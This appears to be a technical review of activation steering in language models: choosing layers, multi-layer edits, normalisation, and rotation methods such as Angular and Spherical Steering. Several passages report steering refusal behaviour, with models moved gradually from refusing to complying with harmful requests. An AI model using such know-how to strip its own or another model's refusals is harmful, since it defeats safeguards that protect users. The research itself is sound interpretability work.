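According to Billa, the trained network could recover the answers in all five families by layer 15, with an accuracy above 0.7. The detailed results fit this claim only for sequences, geography and sums. For word transformations and analogies, A_mlp never rose above about 0.65 and first passed 0.5 at layers 19 and 20. Middle-layer steering may therefore have failed in three families because the answer was in an unreadable form, and in the other two because the answer was perhaps not yet available.

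Steering can change a model's answer at one layer and have no effect at another. Billa took prompts whose correct answer was London and added a vector that pointed from London towards Paris. Adding the vector at layer 22 made Gemma-2-2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13 left the answer unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, the same kind of edit worked at layer 13 but did nothing at layer 8.

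### How far the profile can predict

Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between A_lin and the effect of steering was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five families. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the layers in the same order.) But both quantities rise with depth, so they would correlate somewhat even if neither affected the other. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation was about 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant. A_lin therefore helps predict the effect of steering beyond what depth alone predicts, though depth explains a good part of the original correlation.

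Billa also tested whether the profile can predict which concepts are steerable at all. The test used 24 families with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia, and compared each family's highest A_lin with its largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. Some of the correlation comes from concepts with both numbers close to zero. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models.

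The proposed explanation is that a steering vector raises a token's probability when the output matrix converts the vector itself into a high logit for that token. Results for the contrast between even and odd numbers support this. A_lin peaked at a moderate 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, but steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector, "odd" ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary.

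Decoding the answer more accurately does not necessarily identify a better layer for steering. A linear classifier trained on the activations separated the target answer from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first. For sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. A tuned lens, which adds a learned correction to the logit lens, detected the answers two to five layers earlier than the plain logit lens but gave a worse layer for steering in four of the five families.

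All of these results come from tests with one-token answers. These tests favour late layers, because an edit near the end of the model can directly raise the logit of the right token, which is all these tests require. The profile across layers may be much less informative about behaviour that unfolds over a paragraph.

### Why behaviours often respond to middle layers

For behavioural traits, researchers more often report success near the middle of the model. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranked layers by how accurately a classifier could read the relevant attribute from them, and found that the middle layers were the most effective for steering. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) tested six traits on two 32-layer models with 8 billion parameters each, and found that only layers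 in a narrow band around the middle had an effect. The three persona heads that Izawa and colleagues steered were also all in one layer, which suggests that a model may form a persona at a particular depth.

These findings are compatible with Billa's because the edits need to have different effects. Turning "London" into "Paris" requires making one token more likely, while making an answer sycophantic requires influencing many words, and the right words depend on the question. A vector added after the last layer pushes towards the same tokens whatever the context. If the vector is added in the middle, later layers can turn it into sycophancy that fits the particular question. It can therefore succeed even if the output matrix does not map it directly to the relevant tokens, provided that the later layers respond to it as they would to the concept itself.

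With a factual prompt, later layers may also override a middle-layer edit. The words "Big Ben" are still in the prompt, so attention can retrieve the location from them again after the edit. This would explain why the London prompts were hard to steer at layer 13, although none of these studies tests the explanation directly.

Billa's own experiment with refusal fits this account, since steering worked from the middle of the model onwards. But the experiment measured how well the activations for harmful and harmless requests separated, rather than A_lin, so it does not show that the three regimes apply to behaviour.

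Middle layers are only a good first guess for where to steer. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientiousness, the average probability of the answer matching the trait was 51.58% with edits at layers 21 to 23 and 84.86% with edits at layers 33 to 35, near the end of the network. The test used "Yes" or "No" answers, so the late edits may have acted directly on the answer token, and it is unclear whether they would make a long answer more conscientious.

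### The best layer for each input

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer varies even between questions about the same behaviour. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer turns an input x into max(0, 2x), and steering is meant to raise the output by adding 1 either before or after this step. For x = 2, steering before the step works better, because it raises the output from 4 to 6 rather than to 5. For x = −3, steering after the step works better, because it raises the output from 0 to 1, whereas steering before it leaves the output at 0.

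Gadgil and colleagues looked for this effect in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 40-layer Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 13 datasets, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about one behaviour. They computed steerability at every layer for each question, then compared the best layer for that question with the fixed layer that had the highest average steerability on the dataset.

On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Using each question's best layer raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits because the researchers tried every layer, scored the results against the known answer and kept the best one. The outcome could therefore never be worse than with the fixed layer, and a system in use couldn't choose layers this way because it has no known answer to check against.

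To choose the layer in advance, the researchers trained a small network to predict the best one from an embedding of the question, a vector that represents its meaning. They tested it with both an ordinary difference-of-means steering vector and one that a separate network generates for each input.

| Model | Steering vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
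| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference of means | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Generated for each input | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Difference of means | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Generated for each input | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |

With the difference of means, the predictor achieved roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. It was only moderately accurate, but a layer close to the best one can still work better than the fixed layer. The table also shows that adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer. In both models, a generated vector at a fixed layer did better than a difference-of-means vector at a predicted layer.

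Predicting the layer also reduced the number of questions on which steering failed or backfired. The share of questions with positive steerability rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama and from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen. The choice of layer accounts for some anti-steerable inputs, but many remain.

The predictor still helped when Gadgil and colleagues added text to the prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Its gains for the difference of means ranged from 12% to 47% in this test, even though rewording can move the best layer by up to 17 positions in other tests. Results on truthfulness and safety in open-ended answers were also mostly positive. However, the score compared the probabilities of a desired and an undesired response, so it did not directly measure whether the model's own answers became more truthful or safer.

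### Rules for choosing a layer

The most direct way to choose a layer is a validation sweep, which tests every layer on held-out examples. A 32-layer model requires 32 rounds of testing at each steering strength. Several other methods need less computation because they use only the activations from which the steering vector was built.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score each layer by adding two terms:

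S = D + C

D = B / (B + W)

C = average of cos(δᵢ, v)

D is discriminability, or how well the steering vector separates texts with the concept from texts without it. B measures the distance between the two group averages along the vector, and W measures the scatter within the groups. C is consistency. Each displacement δᵢ is the activation on a text with the concept minus the activation on its paired text without it. If all the displacements point the same way as their average, C is 1.

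In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues also measure separation along the steering vector. They report that their index, d′, reliably identifies the best layer. This is compatible with Billa's finding that a classifier with high accuracy led to poor choices of layer, because a trained classifier can use any direction that separates the groups, while D and d′ measure separation only along the direction that the user is going to add.

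TopoSteer, the method from Nguyen and colleagues, instead scores each layer by how spread out its displacements are. It first rescales the activations so that layers are comparable. It then treats each displacement as a point and measures the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines between points that connects them all. It selects the layer with the longest tree.

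Suppose three displacements along a single direction are 1.9, 2 and 2.1 at one layer, and 1, 2 and 3 at another. Both layers have an average of 2, so their steering vectors are identical. C is also 1 at both, because it depends only on direction. If we ignore the rescaling, the tree has a length of 0.2 at the first layer and 2 at the second, so TopoSteer selects the second. Discriminability tends to be higher at the first, since more variation between examples usually means more overlap between the groups. Nguyen and colleagues prove that TopoSteer's measure and discriminability move in opposite directions when this variation grows and the group averages stay fixed. This shows that the two rules can disagree, but not that a wide spread makes a layer better for steering.

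The researchers compared the rules on six yes/no persona tasks. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the trait after steering at three layers. For the last column, they gave all displacements the same length before computing the tree.

| Model | Unsteered | Random layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
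| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 73.44 | 75.12 | 80.49 | 77.40 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 85.79 | 86.43 | 85.91 | 84.73 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 61.55 | 66.20 | 61.07 | 79.71 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.19 | 84.97 | 85.88 | 85.40 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 82.94 | 81.75 | 83.66 | 83.64 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer did better than LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons across five models and one, two or three layers. That count uses the better of the two TopoSteer versions in each comparison, which a user could pick only after seeing the results. The standard version alone did better in seven comparisons, tied in one and did worse in seven.

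Choosing layers at random was a surprisingly strong baseline. LayerNavigator beat random layers in 13 of the 15 comparisons and standard TopoSteer in 12, but the median advantage was less than one percentage point in both cases. The large gains came from particular models, especially Qwen-3B with the equal-length version. These rules can save a user from testing every layer, but a short validation sweep over their top candidates is still worthwhile.

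### Steering several layers at once

Steering at one layer is quite different from asking for a behaviour in the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that such requests change activations across many layers, generally more in the later ones. Some layers in between added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. Steering at several layers may come closer to this pattern, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each layer added. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers and 201,376 sets of five.

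The edits also accumulate in the residual stream. Suppose a user adds K vectors of length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is c. If the layers in between neither amplify nor shrink them, the length of the total edit is:

length = √(K + K(K − 1)c)

Nelwan and Wicaksono found an average cosine of 0.65 between the vectors of the effective layers in Llama-3-8B. With that cosine between each pair, three unit vectors add up to a length of about 2.6, and five to about 4.2. A common correction divides the strength by √K, where K is the number of layers, but this keeps the total constant only if the vectors are at right angles. At a cosine of 0.65, five layers would still produce an edit 1.9 times as long as one layer does.

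Neighbouring layers have such similar vectors that they can often replace one another. Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all sets of three layers for each question. Among questions where steering had room to help, the best set included one of the bottom three layers, which do almost nothing, in a third of cases for Llama and 61% for Aya-Expanse-8B. Two active layers were enough for those questions. Where a third active layer helped, it raised the probability of the right answer by another seven or eight percentage points.

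Steering more layers can also ruin the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the models to explain their answers and counted a severe collapse whenever steering raised the perplexity of an explanation by more than 100. Across the layer choices they tested, steering one trait in Llama, the desire to create allies, produced 30 collapses with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. All other combinations of trait, model and strength rule produced 27 in total, so a user who had tested only the other traits might have missed the problem.

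Steering a fixed set of layers also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Nelwan and Wicaksono used the known answers to find the layers with the best average effect for each trait and model. Steering one layer turned 12 correct answers wrong out of 2,400 test cases. Steering five turned 249 correct answers wrong and corrected only 228. LayerNavigator's fixed sets harmed fluency less, but with three layers they lowered the average probability of the right answer on three of the six traits tested on Aya.

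One remedy is to rank the layers separately for each prompt, add them one at a time, and stop when another layer no longer helps. A classifier predicts which answer the steering should favour, so the method doesn't need the correct answer during use, but it does need labelled training data for each trait and model. The ranking achieved 93% of the best possible three-layer improvement on Llama and 65% on Aya. With the stopping rule, the method used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya, and the average rise in perplexity on Llama fell from 9.4 to 5.6.

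When Nguyen and colleagues later compared this method with TopoSteer on their five models, it averaged 81.25%, against 78.90% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long to run. Both studies used yes/no questions, so they provide little evidence about the best number of layers for open-ended writing. For open-ended writing, Gadgil and colleagues generally got better results from their top two or three predicted layers than from one. On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means worked better with two layers than with one, while the vectors generated for each input worked better with a single layer.

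An edit at one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so vectors computed from the unsteered model may no longer be suitable. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the vectors and layer scores after each edit. For standard TopoSteer, this gave slightly worse results in eight of ten comparisons.

These comparisons mostly keep the strength fixed while changing the layers. Nguyen and colleagues used α = 1 throughout, and Nelwan and Wicaksono used either 1 or 1/√K. Since the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, the same vector at the same α can be a proportionally larger edit at an early layer than at a late one. Some layers that look poor in these tests may only have needed a different strength.

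## Three kinds of normalisation and what each changes

Researchers use the word "normalise" for three different steering operations:

- Vector scaling gives the steering vector a standard length, usually 1, before the user multiplies it by α.
- Norm-relative strength sets α as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at the chosen layer.
- Norm preservation gives the activation its original length back after the edit.

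Vector scaling changes only the units of α. If a difference-of-means vector v has a length of 4, adding it at a strength of 2 is the same edit as adding its unit-length version at a strength of 8. With s for the unit vector v/‖v‖:

αv = (α‖v‖)s

For raw vectors, a strength of 1 is a natural reference point. Adding v once moves the average activation without the concept exactly to the average with it, since μ₋ + v = μ₊. With a unit vector, a strength of 1 could cover most of that distance at one layer and almost none of it at another.

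Norm-relative strength makes edits comparable across layers and models. Norm preservation changes the edit itself, and researchers disagree about whether it helps.

### Why activations differ in length

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and adding a vector at right angles to the stream always makes it longer, so norms tend to grow with depth. Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* that this growth makes tuning α brittle. Dang and Ngo (2026) report in *Selective Steering* that the norms of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rise quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and rise steeply again near the output.

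Norms also vary between tokens at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation at three quarters of the depth of seven models, using ten collections of text. For five of the models, the table gives the coefficient of variation they reported, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

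| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The values in the middle column are so high partly because of the first token of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models this token acts as an attention sink, a position that draws a lot of attention whatever it contains, and its norm can be far larger than those of other tokens. The norms stabilise after the first few tokens. The norms of generated tokens vary much less in the instruction-tuned models, but not in the base model.

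Gemma is an exception, because its norms vary between prompts even at a single position. At the last token, they varied by 17% across a set of biomedical questions and by 88% across a set of scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this is because Gemma has extra layers that normalise after the attention and feed-forward blocks as well as before them. To find the α that produced a given effect, they had to search a much wider range for Gemma than for the other models.

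### The same strength at three lengths

Suppose a user adds a unit vector at α = 10 to an activation at right angles to it. If the activation has length r, its angular concept score (the cosine of its angle to the steering vector) becomes:

γ = α / √(r² + α²)

| Norm before steering | γ after steering | Norm after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 51.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 100.5 |

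Adding the same vector at the same strength turns the shortest activation 45 degrees towards the concept, but turns the longest one less than 6 degrees. If a paper reports that α = 10 worked, a user with another model can't tell how far to turn the activations without knowing the activation norms in the original model.

Norm-relative strength solves this part of the problem. If α = kr, the length cancels and γ becomes k/√(1 + k²), so k = 0.2 gives a score of 0.20 in all three rows. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, the best strength was around half the typical activation size, which would give a score of about 0.45 from the same starting position.

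But activations rarely start at exactly right angles to the vector. If the score before steering is c, the score afterwards is:

γ = (c + k) / √(1 + 2kc + k²)

With k = 0.2, an activation that starts at −0.3 ends at −0.10, and one that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.46. In practice a user would also set α from a layer's average norm, so the edit would still be proportionally smaller for an unusually long activation and larger for an unusually short one. To give every token the same score, the method has to adjust the strength for each token.

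### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six steering methods by splitting each activation into an angle and a length. Let r be the activation's length and c its score before steering. Let w be the unit vector for whatever remains of the activation's direction after removing the part along s. Then:

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) w)

The term with s is the part of the activation along the concept, and the term with w is everything else. All six methods keep the direction w, but they differ in how they change the total length and the balance between the two terms.

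| Method | Activation after steering | Keeps the original length | Gives every token the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αs | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | r(h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with a separate α for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) w) | Yes | Yes |
| Additive spherical steering | r(cos θ′ s + sin θ′ w) | Yes | No |
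| Spherical steering with norm scaling | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Additive spherical steering turns each activation by a fixed angle Δθ, so the new angle θ′ is the original angle minus Δθ, or zero if that would be negative. Norm scaling separately controls the activation's length. For example, β = 1.2 makes it 20% longer.

Matched addition finds the α that each token needs to reach a target score. Adding s leaves the term with w at r√(1 − c²). For the final score to be γ, the term with s must be γ/√(1 − γ²) times as large. Subtracting the amount already present gives:

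α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

If an activation of length 10 is at right angles to the concept and the target score is 0.7, matched addition uses α = 9.8. This changes (s, w) from (0, 10) to (9.8, 10) and increases the activation's length to 14. Spherical steering changes (s, w) to (7, 7.1), which points in the same direction as the result of matched addition but keeps the length at 10. This shrinks the part of the activation at right angles to the concept by nearly 30%.

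### What the tests on seven models found

The first experiment tested whether the length, or norm, of an activation vector carries information about a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. One probe received the raw activation, another the activation rescaled to unit length, and a third only the norm.

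Rescaling the activations barely changed probe accuracy. For example, accuracy on a sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% with raw activations and 92.4% with rescaled ones. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the difference never exceeded 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. This held for Gemma too, even though its norms vary so much. Its probes were weaker overall, however, and reached only 58% on truthfulness.

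This is good evidence that a linear probe doesn't need the length to recognise these concepts. Length may still matter for steering, since recognising a concept and controlling it are different tasks. For the steering tests, Aparin and Gaintseva edited the residual stream three quarters of the way through each model, at every token position during generation. They measured the intended effect on each dataset, accuracy on MMLU, and the steered model's perplexity on 200 passages from Wikipedia.

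Matched addition and spherical steering had similar effects at low scores. At high scores, spherical steering raised perplexity far more and lowered MMLU accuracy more. Both methods turned every activation to the same angle, so the extra harm came from spherical steering keeping each activation's original length.

Preserving an activation's length does not by itself determine how much damage steering causes. Ordinary addition and renormalised addition also differ only in the length of the resulting activation, yet they performed almost identically when Aparin and Gaintseva matched the two methods' average scores. Additive spherical steering and renormalised addition both preserve length, but additive spherical steering had much higher perplexity at high scores.

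Differences between tokens probably explain some of this. Ordinary addition at a fixed α hardly turns a very long activation. Additive spherical steering turns it by the same angle as any other, and the matched methods move it all the way to the target score. If the edit covers an attention sink, ordinary addition may leave it nearly intact while the other methods disrupt it. Aparin and Gaintseva found that tokens ended up with very different scores under the fixed-strength methods, but they did not test the role of attention sinks.

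The score was held fixed and only β was varied, to isolate the effect of length. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over the tests.

| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2, which makes the activation 20% longer, cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity fell in all 70 folds (separate splits of the data), and a longer activation might have lowered it further, since 1.2 was the largest β tested. The improvement in task score over the unsteered model changed little, from 3.5 percentage points at β = 1.0 to 4.8 at β = 1.2.

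But the extra length matters most at strengths where steering has already failed. Even the best setting at γ = 0.7 multiplied perplexity by more than 80, so the model had largely lost its ability to predict ordinary text. The task effect was also smaller there than at γ = 0.3, where scores improved by about 6 points. At γ = 0.3, the extra length reduced the perplexity multiple only from 1.71 to 1.69. The reduction was somewhat larger in the 70-billion-parameter model, from 1.96 to 1.78.

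In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept γ and the length fixed but varied the rest of the activation by turning w by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by more than a fifth. The damage was greatest when they turned w towards directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and smallest for random directions. Two edits with the same angle to the concept and the same length can therefore do different amounts of harm.

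### Why extra length might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm partly determines its "representational capacity", or how much information it can hold. If so, strong steering at a fixed norm uses much of that capacity for the concept and leaves less for the context the model needs to write fluently. Increasing the norm would make up for this. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments do not measure capacity directly.

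The simplest version of this explanation is unlikely because each block reads a normalised copy of the stream. The next block therefore receives the same input whether the edited activation has length 10 or 12. The balance between the concept and everything else depends only on γ, so extra length cannot give the block more of the context.

Length can still matter, because the block adds its output to the stream itself. Call the edited activation z and the block's output Δ. If the user makes z longer by a factor β, the block still produces Δ, and the stream becomes:

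βz + Δ = β(z + Δ/β)

The next normalisation removes the β outside the brackets, leaving only the smaller weight on Δ. The same happens at every later block and at the final normalisation before the output matrix. If every token gets the same β, making the activations 20% longer has the same effect on the output as keeping their length and dividing everything the later blocks add by 1.2. This also holds for Gemma, because its extra normalisation layers apply to the blocks' outputs and do not depend on the length of the stream.

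Suppose steering has produced the activation (6, 8), where the first entry represents the concept, and the next block adds (−2, 2). The result is (4, 10), with a concept score of 0.37. If the activation is 20% longer, it starts as (7.2, 9.6) and becomes (5.2, 11.6), with a score of 0.41, so the block undoes less of the edit.

Perplexity therefore plausibly falls because strong steering gives the later blocks unfamiliar input, which makes their outputs unreliable, and normalisation reduces the weight of those outputs. The results at low scores fit this explanation. At γ = 0.1, the blocks receive almost normal input, and reducing the weight of their outputs made perplexity slightly worse. A modified capacity explanation could also be right, because a longer activation preserves more of what the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, including context.

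This is an inference from the architecture, and it could be tested by repeating the β experiment at several depths. The effect of length should disappear when the edit comes after the last block, since no later outputs remain. Aparin and Gaintseva steered each model at only one depth, so their results do not settle the question.

### Steering by rotation

Vu and Nguyen designed Angular Steering to avoid choosing an α that depends on the norm. It rotates activations within a plane in activation space and leaves their components outside the plane unchanged. One axis of the plane, b₁, is a difference-of-means direction. Vu and Nguyen compute a candidate for b₁ at two points in every layer, then choose the one most similar to all the others. The second axis, b₂, is the main direction in which the candidates vary across layers, made orthogonal to b₁.

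There are two ways to rotate. Rotating by an angle φ turns every activation by the same amount. Rotating to an angle θ moves every activation to the same final angle in the plane:

h′ = h − proj(h) + ‖proj(h)‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Here proj(h) is the part of the activation that lies in the plane. Suppose its coordinates are (3, 4), so it has length 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), and rotating it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5). Both rotations keep the length at 5. Vu and Nguyen mainly use rotation to a target angle.

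Angular Steering argues for rotation partly because adding a vector before RMSNorm already acts as a rotation of the block's input. Angular Steering can rotate an activation to any angle in a chosen plane, whereas addition can turn it towards the added vector but never past it, and projecting out a concept always leaves it at 90 degrees to the concept's direction.

A large rotation in the plane may change the activation only slightly, because the plane may contain only a small part of it. If an activation of length 10 has a part of length 3 in the plane, its score with b₁ can only range from −0.3 to 0.3, even over a full turn. A rotation of 180 degrees may be a smaller edit than raising γ to 0.7 for the whole activation. However, Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation before every attention and feed-forward block, so small edits can add up.

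The method was tested mainly on refusal, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using an angle every 10 degrees. The models moved gradually between refusing and complying as the angle changed. A random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters. Models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle tested. The two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, sometimes in the wrong language.

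An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards b₁, kept perplexity more stable, but Qwen2.5-3B still did worse on general benchmarks at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suggest that other features share the plane and that small models are more prone to this overlap.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates the activation towards the target direction along a geodesic, the shortest route between two directions on a sphere. The plane of rotation therefore depends on the activation instead of being fixed in advance. A gate also adjusts the strength for each activation. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method compares the activation with the concept direction and with that direction's exact opposite, then rotates the activation when it is close enough to the opposite.

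*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives details of a gate in this style. The gate score is the probability that the activation belongs with the opposite direction minus the probability that it belongs with the concept. If these probabilities come from a softmax over κ times the two cosines, the score simplifies to:

gate score = −tanh(κc)

With κ = 20, the value in that study, the score is 0.76 for an activation with a cosine of −0.05 to the concept and −0.76 for one with a cosine of 0.05. Their angles to the concept differ by less than six degrees. A gate this sharp can treat similar tokens very differently, which could be a new source of brittleness.

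The gate also makes it harder to say why the method works. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* cautions that some of its results mix the effects of rotation and the gate, and it does not test a version without the gate. Aparin and Gaintseva's spherical steering has no gate and forces every token to the same score, so its high perplexity at γ = 0.7 does not mean that the gated method would do equally badly.

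### Is norm preservation essential?

Dang and Ngo conclude that preserving the norm of activations is essential and that Angular Steering's formula fails to do so. Their alternative, Selective Steering, rotates activations by a fixed angle, but only at layers where the average activations for the two sets of texts have opposite signs along the concept direction. In tests on refusal with eight models of up to 9 billion parameters, Selective Steering generally matched or beat the other methods at changing the behaviour, and it kept the text much more coherent in the smaller models.

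Dang and Ngo's proof of the violation has a gap. They expect Angular Steering to leave the activation unchanged at θ = 0, show that it usually changes the activation, and infer that the length must have changed too. But θ is the target angle, so setting θ = 0 turns the part of the activation in the plane to b₁. In the earlier example, that part goes from (3, 4) to (5, 0), which changes its direction but keeps its length at 5.

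The formula in fact preserves length for any activation. It replaces the part in the plane with another vector of the same length and leaves the rest alone, and the two parts are at right angles:

‖h′‖² = ‖h − proj(h)‖² + ‖proj(h)‖² = ‖h‖²

This requires b₁ and b₂ to have length 1 and be at right angles, as both papers specify. An implementation could still break the rule, for example through rounding errors, but Dang and Ngo's argument is about the formula.

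Dang and Ngo also compared the two formulas at the same layers and the same angle setting. Selective Steering's formula changed the behaviour strongly, while Angular Steering's barely changed it. They attribute the difference to norm preservation, but the same setting produces different final angles in the two formulas. For an activation that starts at 53 degrees, a setting of 200 gives a final angle of 253 degrees with Selective Steering and 200 degrees with Angular Steering. Dang and Ngo had also chosen the setting that worked best for Selective Steering. A fair comparison would choose the best setting for each formula separately, or match the final angles.

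Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of layers matters a great deal. It applied the same norm-preserving rotation to different sets of layers. Steering the selected layers changed the behaviour much more than steering the early layers, the late layers, a random half of the layers or all of them. Norm preservation cannot explain these differences, since every version preserved the norm.

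*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of safety steering, provides some independent support for rotation. It reports that a rotation protected better against harmful requests than an additive edit designed to match it. However, the additive edit was a straight step along a tangent, which turns an activation less than a rotation of the same length does, so the two edits may have differed in angle as well as norm.

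The studies by Dang and Ngo and by Aparin and Gaintseva also differ in several ways that could produce opposite results:

| | Aparin and Gaintseva | Dang and Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| Where they edit | The residual stream at one layer | Several layers, with activations taken after the normalisation step |
| Behaviour | Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity | Refusal |
| Angle | Between the whole activation and the concept | Within a fixed plane |
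| Perplexity | Of the steered model on ordinary text | Of the text that the steered model writes |

In principle, the most important difference is probably where the edit is made. If a user lengthens the residual stream, the next block normalises it before using it, but nothing corrects the change if the user lengthens the normalised copy instead. In a standard attention block, doubling the length of every input doubles both the queries (the vectors used to search for relevant information) and the keys they are compared with. Their products, which determine how much attention each token receives, become four times as large. Keeping the original length is therefore a sensible precaution after the normalisation step, even if it isn't always the best choice in the residual stream.

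Both formulas in Dang and Ngo's comparison with Angular Steering preserve length, though, so this difference cannot explain their results. The different angles are a better explanation. The results support choosing layers carefully but do not establish that norm preservation is essential. Aparin and Gaintseva tested length more cleanly by changing it while holding the angle fixed. Their results suggest that length matters little at moderate strengths, at least for a single edit to the residual stream.

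### What rotation leaves to tune

Rotation removes the need to adjust α to the norm of each layer, token or model. It also limits the search, since α can be arbitrarily large but Vu and Nguyen could cover the whole circle with 36 angles. The user still has to choose the angle, the direction or plane, the layers, and a rule for which activations to rotate. Vu and Nguyen chose their plane by a heuristic that they acknowledge may not work well for every behaviour or model.

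An angle is easier to compare between models than a raw α, but the same angle can still affect models differently. At γ = 0.5 with the original length preserved, spherical steering multiplied perplexity by about 8 on average across Aparin and Gaintseva's seven models, and by about 19 in the largest. A user who moves to a new model can reasonably start with the same γ, but has to check the angle at which the text begins to degrade.

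## How strong steering takes activations outside the training distribution

A common explanation for the collapse of strongly steered text is that steering pushes activations outside the range that occurred in training. An activation is off-distribution if it is unlike those the model produces on ordinary text without intervention. What is normal depends on the layer and the token position. An activation can be unusual in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

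### Four kinds of unusual activation

The simplest way steering can take an activation outside the training distribution is by giving it an unusual length. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the residual stream at the last prompt token in four models. At a given layer, the standard deviation of the norm was 2.5% to 7.3% of its mean, depending on the model. Adding a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it raises the norm by 41%, which is more than five standard deviations even in the most variable of those models. Rescaling the steered activation to its original norm completely corrects the change in length.

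Steering can also make an activation point in an unusual direction. Suppose ordinary activations at some layer have angular concept scores between −0.1 and 0.2, and steering produces a score of 0.7. Rescaling the steered activation doesn't change this score, because it multiplies every entry by the same number.

In the third case, the activation's length and individual entries look normal, but the entries never occur in that combination. Many researchers think that ordinary activations lie in a curved region, called the activation manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the full space. Suppose the activations for the twelve months form a circle, with January at (1, 0, 10) and July at (−1, 0, 10). The third entry represents what the months have in common. The point halfway between January and July is (0, 0, 10). Its entries are all within the usual range, and its length is 10, close to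 the usual 10.05. But it is at the centre of the circle, where there are no months. Rescaling it to the usual length moves it to (0, 0, 10.05), which is still about 1 away from every month.

Finally, an activation can be typical for the model but wrong for its context. Suppose a model is answering "What day is two days after Monday?" and a user replaces its activation with the average activation for questions whose answer is Friday. The replacement resembles activations the model often produces, so its length needs no correction. But the earlier tokens still pose a question whose answer is Wednesday, and later layers can use information from both those tokens and the replacement.

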